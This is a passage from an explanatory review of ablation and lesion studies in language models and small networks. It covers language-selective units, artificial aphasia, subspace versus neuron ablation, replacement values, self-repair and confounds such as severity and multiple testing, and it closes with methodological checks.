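AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about language. They borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, picked the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the made-up words, and set those units to zero.

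Disabling 1 per cent of units in this way left ten models unable to produce sensible language. Given "The quick brown fox", one model continued by repeating "fool". When the same number of random units were disabled instead, it correctly continued "jumps over the lazy dog". Disabling just 0.125 per cent of units in this way caused a large drop on language tests, while disabling as many random units had little effect.

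The same approach worked less well for reasoning. The researchers looked for units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, and others that responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Disabling the arithmetic units had the expected effect on difficult maths problems in only three of ten models, and disabling the false-belief units had the expected effect on social reasoning in only four.

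People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others are thinking. AlKhamissi and colleagues think models are different, because a model without its language units can't understand a question and so can't do any task posed in words. Yet Han and colleagues found that disabling language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point.

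These results are probably compatible, because the two groups disabled different things. Comparing sentences with made-up words picks out units involved in almost any aspect of reading a sentence, while comparing "keys" with "key" picks out neurons that handle a particular point of grammar. Han and colleagues also used replacement values from another well-formed problem, so their language neurons still received fairly normal signals during a physics question. When they set the neurons to zero instead in one model, other domains still lost only 0.7 points, but language tasks lost just 8.5, so most of the model's language ability had survived. A model may be able to reason without some of its grammar neurons, yet be unable to reason if it can't read the question.

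In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that AlKhamissi and colleagues found a language network. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and even rounding their values can ruin a model. A search for large differences in activation might pick out these neurons, while randomly chosen sets of units would mostly miss them. The worry is reasonable, but AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a statistic that adjusts for how much each unit varies, so a large activation alone would not put a unit at the top.

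In models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Hanna and colleagues used a test that is close to the reverse of a lesion. For each task, they looked for a small set of connections, called a circuit, that preserves at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when they corrupt everything else. They compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, with five that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city.

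Circuits for the form tasks shared few connections, whereas they should share many if models had a single language system. The typical overlap between two of them was 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap between a form task and a use task was 0.11. There was more sign of a division between form and use when the researchers made a model do one task using only the circuit for another. A circuit typically recovered 11 per cent of normal performance when both were form tasks and 14 per cent when both were use tasks, but only 1 to 5 per cent across the two groups. The groups differ, but 11 per cent is far too little to suggest that one language module does all the form tasks.

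Han and colleagues found a sharper separation than Hanna and colleagues, with an average overlap of 12.9 per cent within domains and 3.0 per cent across them. Much of the disagreement may come from how many components each group counted. When Han and colleagues included the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlaps were 14.1 and 10.2 per cent, very close to those of Hanna and colleagues. The most important neurons seem to be fairly specialised, while the many less important ones are widely shared. The comparison is only rough, because one study counted neurons and the other counted connections. Han and colleagues also used much larger models and divided reasoning into three domains, and either choice could have sharpened the separation.

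### Do damaged models resemble people with aphasia?

The studies so far chose components for their importance to a task, but strokes don't damage tissue on that basis. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) didn't use that criterion either. Instead, it zeroed part or all of one type of connection in one layer at a time, in five models of about 1 billion parameters. Another language model, Gemini, then checked the damaged models' writing for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

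Damage to attention caused at least one symptom in 56.8 per cent of responses, and damage to feed-forward blocks did so in 59.4 per cent. The mixture of symptoms differed slightly. Feed-forward damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. The largest shift that Roll and colleagues list for feed-forward damage, towards unclear meaning, was only 2.2 percentage points. Neither kind of damage spared one set of abilities while destroying another, so this is much weaker than the double dissociation between token heads and concept heads. One explanation is that each lesion hit a mixture of components with different functions.

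Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, while false starts and sound-like errors in words were most common after damage a little past the middle of the network.

The researchers compared the models' writing with 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia. Some lesions produced writing that resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, as earlier studies had reported, but the differences were larger than the similarities. Meaning was unclear in 45.2 per cent of the human texts and 14.4 per cent of the models' texts, while 43.4 per cent of the models' texts got stuck in repetition, compared with 10.9 per cent of the human texts. In a smaller set of texts that human experts had scored, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome and none of the 255 model samples did.

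Some of the repetition arose because the researchers generated text by always choosing the most likely next token. Even so, they conclude that the typical combinations of symptoms in human aphasia depend on how the brain learns and processes language, and are not what any damaged language system would produce. Their larger models were also harder to damage. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they detected symptoms only when they disabled components in several layers at once.

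## What can make an ablation result misleading?

Researchers running an ablation choose which parts to disable, what to replace them with, how much damage to do and which tasks to test. Any of these choices can create a misleading dissociation or hide a real one.

### Neurons or directions

Most of the ablations described so far disabled whole neurons or attention heads. But a network can separate two functions without giving either one its own neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and function A depends on the sum of their activities while function B depends on the difference. A then corresponds to the direction (1, 1) and B to (1, −1). If the activities are (3, 1), A receives 3 + 1 = 4 and B receives 3 − 1 = 2.

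Silencing the second neuron leaves (3, 0), so A and B both receive 3. Silencing the first leaves (0, 1), so A receives 1 and B receives −1. Either way, both functions get the wrong signal. But (3, 1) can be written as 2 × (1, 1) + (1, −1). Removing the part along (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), so A receives 0 and B still receives 2. Someone who silenced neurons would conclude that A and B share a mechanism, even though removing directions would produce a perfect double dissociation.

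In a larger network, a function may need several directions, which together form a subspace. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such subspaces in small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and feed their own activity back in. Each network had 256 units and had learned eleven tasks. The main comparison was between responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, because these tasks require different computations. The researchers divided the network's activity into a part for each task and a remainder, then set one part to zero throughout new trials. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

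index = max(min(T₁, T₂) − max(O₁, O₂), 0)

T₁ and T₂ are the losses of accuracy on the task that each ablation targets, and O₁ and O₂ are the losses on the other task. Suppose that removing A's part lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on A and 10 on B, while removing B's part lowers it by 50 points on B and 5 on A. The index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A score above zero guarantees a crossover, because the smaller intended loss must exceed the larger unintended one. A score of zero is less informative, because it covers both ablations that narrowly fail this condition and ablations that destroy performance on both tasks.

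| Type of network | Single units | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The two types differ in the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. Softplus outputs are always positive, while tanh outputs run from −1 to 1. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, so silencing units was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh networks only 30 per cent did, and silencing them did too much damage to the other task. Searching for a better grouping of units raised the index only to 0.08. A rotation chooses new axes at right angles, as in the two-neuron example, and this revealed a separation that silencing units had missed. A general linear map also allows other angles and can stretch some directions more than others. Since it includes every rotation, the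 slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 probably comes from imperfect training.

A map with 256 × 256 adjustable numbers, trained on the two tasks, might create the separation instead of finding it. Saha and colleagues tested this with pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052. They also trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned maps scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. So a flexible map is not enough by itself to produce a double dissociation. But the method only tests for a division between two tasks that the researchers have chosen, so it cannot show that this is the network's main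 division.

The motion and colour networks also show that finding information in a network is different from finding what the network needs to perform the task. A single direction accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

This matters for the larger vision and language models in the same paper, where the evidence comes from retrieval tests that looked up each item's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In one vision model, an image's neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace. In language models, one subspace grouped sentences by grammar and another by meaning. The paper's abstract describes these as dissociations "under subspace ablation", but the researchers did not test whether removing a subspace made these models lose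 an ability. They call that test the natural next step.

### What replaces the missing activity

The rest of the model still receives some value from a disabled component. Suppose a neuron's activity is 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular. A later component subtracts 10, then favours a plural verb if the result is positive and a singular verb if it is negative. Half the test sentences have plural subjects.

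| Replacement value | What the later component gets | Verb chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | Always singular | 50% |
| Average (10) | 0 | A guess | About 50% |
| Value from the opposite sentence | −1 for plural, +1 for singular | Always wrong | 0% |

Zeros and averages give about the same accuracy here, but zeroing may also disrupt other abilities that depend on the later component, because it produces a signal of −10, ten times as strong as anything that component normally receives. The average removes the information about number but keeps the signal in its normal range. A value from the opposite sentence also stays in the normal range, but it supplies false information, so the loss of accuracy reflects both how much the model relies on the neuron and how easily false information changes its output.

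Feucht et al., AlKhamissi et al. and Han et al. used different replacements for the ablated activations, which makes their results harder to compare. A double dissociation that appears with only one of these replacement methods may be an effect of the method.

Other components can also make up for a loss. A language model's layers run in order, so later layers can respond when an earlier layer's output is missing. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023), an early description of it, found that disabling one attention layer could cause another layer to compensate.

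Self-repair can make a shared component look specialised. Suppose a component contributes 40 points of accuracy to each of two tasks, A and B, and a later component can recover 35 of those points on A but none on B. Disabling the first component then lowers accuracy by 5 points on A and 40 on B. If another shared component has a backup for B but not for A, the two ablations form a double dissociation.

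Chater gives an everyday example of how backups can mislead. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write well with it. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. The two people show opposite deficits because the tasks have different backups, even though healthy people use the same limbs for both. In a language model, researchers can check for backups by looking for later components whose output changes after the ablation and disabling those too.

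### Severity, and scores that overlap

Two ablations can also have different effects because one does more damage overall, and two tasks may decline at different rates as a shared system fails. Researchers can measure an ablation's severity by how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) controlled for severity this way in small language models but still had to withdraw the results.

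Some people with brain injuries can write but not read, and others can read but not write. Saldaña Ulloa asked whether comprehension and production could be separately impaired in a language model in a similar way. He counted a word as comprehended if the model gave it a higher probability than one competitor, and as produced if it was the model's first choice from the whole vocabulary. For single-token words, these definitions made half of the double dissociation impossible. A word that is more probable than every other word in the vocabulary is also more probable than the competitor, so no model could produce a word without comprehending it, whatever its internal design.

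Saldaña Ulloa then disabled one attention head, attention block or feed-forward block at a time and compared how far graded versions of the two scores fell. A few ablations did far more harm than the rest. In GPT-2, the largest loss of production was more than 100 times the median loss. Three successive indices of selective damage mainly measured overall damage to the model, and each flagged the most damaging ablations as selective. Using ranks instead of raw losses fixed this, but with several hundred components, chance alone could produce a rank difference of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, so no component could stand out.

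The last attempt pooled all the ablations and compared those of similar severity. Damage to comprehension and damage to production rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.48, which looked like evidence of a shared mechanism. But the two scores overlapped. Let *a* be the log-probability of the correct word, *b* that of the competitor and *c* that of the model's first choice:

comprehension = *a* − *b*

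production = *a* − *c*

Anything that lowers *a* lowers both scores. Changes in *a* alone explained 96 per cent of the variation in production damage and 57 per cent of the variation in comprehension damage. Removing the shared term reduced the correlation to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance. Matching for severity could not correct for this, because the fault was in the scores. A study that tests each ability on separate prompts, as Feucht and colleagues did with copying and translation, avoids this particular overlap.

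### Searching until a pattern appears

Juola and Plunkett found opposite deficits among 1,065 random lesions to one network. A targeted search can find a particular deficit more easily than random lesions can, and that deficit may disappear when the task changes.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search of this kind. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also trained it to recognise the garbled text that damaged language models often produce. They then gave 11 language models the same two tasks and looked for attention heads whose removal made the answers resemble a chosen type of aphasia. They zeroed each head alone and ranked the heads by the classifier's score. They disabled heads in that order until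 the classifier gave the chosen type a probability above 50 per cent, then restored any heads that did not have to be disabled to get that result.

This worked in 54 of 66 attempts. With 101 attention heads disabled, Llama-2-13B's entire story of Cinderella was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier labelled it Broca's aphasia, in which people speak in short, effortful phrases and often omit grammatical words.

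However, each success was a single answer to a single prompt. In four of the models, the researchers compared 18 successful lesions across the two tasks, and only one produced its target deficit on both. That lesion's target was aphasia of any type, so none of the 18 reproduced a specific type. The classifier had learned from both tasks, so unfamiliar material is unlikely to explain the failure. The lesions did do lasting harm. Across all 54, the damaged models typically answered 4 of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. But a double dissociation depends on the type of deficit, which did not carry over from one task to the other.

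Even on the original task, restoring one head's normal output while the model processed the prompt usually removed the target deficit, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were garbled text and only 13 per cent resembled healthy speech.

Another method in the same paper worked better on new prompts. The researchers averaged a model's activity over many transcripts of one type of aphasia, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the resulting direction to an intact model. This produced the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for the Broca's and Wernicke's lesions in the same models. Directions based on many examples seem to capture something more general than a set of heads chosen to change one answer. But adding a direction shows that it can cause a deficit, not that the healthy model depends on it.

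Running many tests, like trying many lesions, makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, ran 300 double-dissociation tests, of which one passed. Each test measured whether removing one kind of information from a language model's features, such as information about sentence boundaries, selectively worsened predictions of the matching brain activity, not whether the model lost an ability. If each test had even a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, about three would be expected to pass. Jia reported all 300 and did not count the one pass as evidence of a match between models and brains.

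### What was the broken part for?

A reliable double dissociation can still lead researchers to misdescribe a system's parts. When a machine's design is known, researchers can check their description against it.

In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple electrical system. Unlike Plaut's reading network, the system had separate modules, but the pattern of failures was a poor guide to them. They concluded that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

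A related paper describes a network in which one setting controls both tasks. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network that draws loops and spirals by computing each value from the two before it:

x(n+1) = λ × x(n) × (1 − x(n−1))

The number λ sets the strength of the feedback. Plotting each value against the one before it gives a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. Suppose the network uses a λ of 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that removes more excitatory than inhibitory connections might weaken the feedback by 5 per cent. The λ for loops then falls to 2.05 × 0.95, or about 1.95, and the network can produce only spirals. Damage that strengthens the feedback by 5 per cent raises the λ for spirals to about 2.05, and the network can produce only loops.

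The result is a full crossover in a network that has no separate parts for the two tasks. Single units aren't acting as modules either, because the network spreads the calculation evenly over many units. The usual argument from a crossover assumes that damage reduces a capacity that both tasks need. Feedback strength doesn't fit that assumption, because it can be too low for one task or too high for the other.

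Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip that ran early video games, removed its transistors one at a time, and tested whether it could still run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing certain transistors stopped one game and left the others running. If one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and another stops only *Space Invaders*, they form a double dissociation, even though the chip has no module for either game. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game may need an operation that the others don't use.

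If disabling a transistor stops a game, it would be a mistake to name the transistor after that game. Chater gives a similar example, in which someone concludes that people digest prawns and peanuts in separate systems because some people are allergic to only one of them.

### Checks on an ablation study

These cases suggest five checks:

- Researchers should look for a crossover that is larger than chance would produce, using scores that can move independently. It should be possible, before any ablation, for a model to fail either task and pass the other.
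- They should compare ablations of similar severity. Disabling the same number of components does not ensure this, because a few components can matter far more than the rest.
- They need random controls. Random sets of the same size may do almost no harm, which makes them easy to beat, so a harder test uses random sets that disturb the model's output as much as the chosen set does. For a learned subspace, the equivalent controls are random maps with the same amount of stretching and maps trained on shuffled answers.
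- They should test the chosen components on fresh tasks, including some that look different but should need the same function. With the microprocessor, someone who suspected that a transistor helped with addition could run a new program that did little except add.
- They should use several ablation methods, replacing activity with zeros, averages and values from other inputs, and removing subspaces as well as neurons. If a deficit appears only with zeros, the cause may be an abnormal level of activity in the rest of the model, much as a change in feedback stopped the drawing network from making loops.
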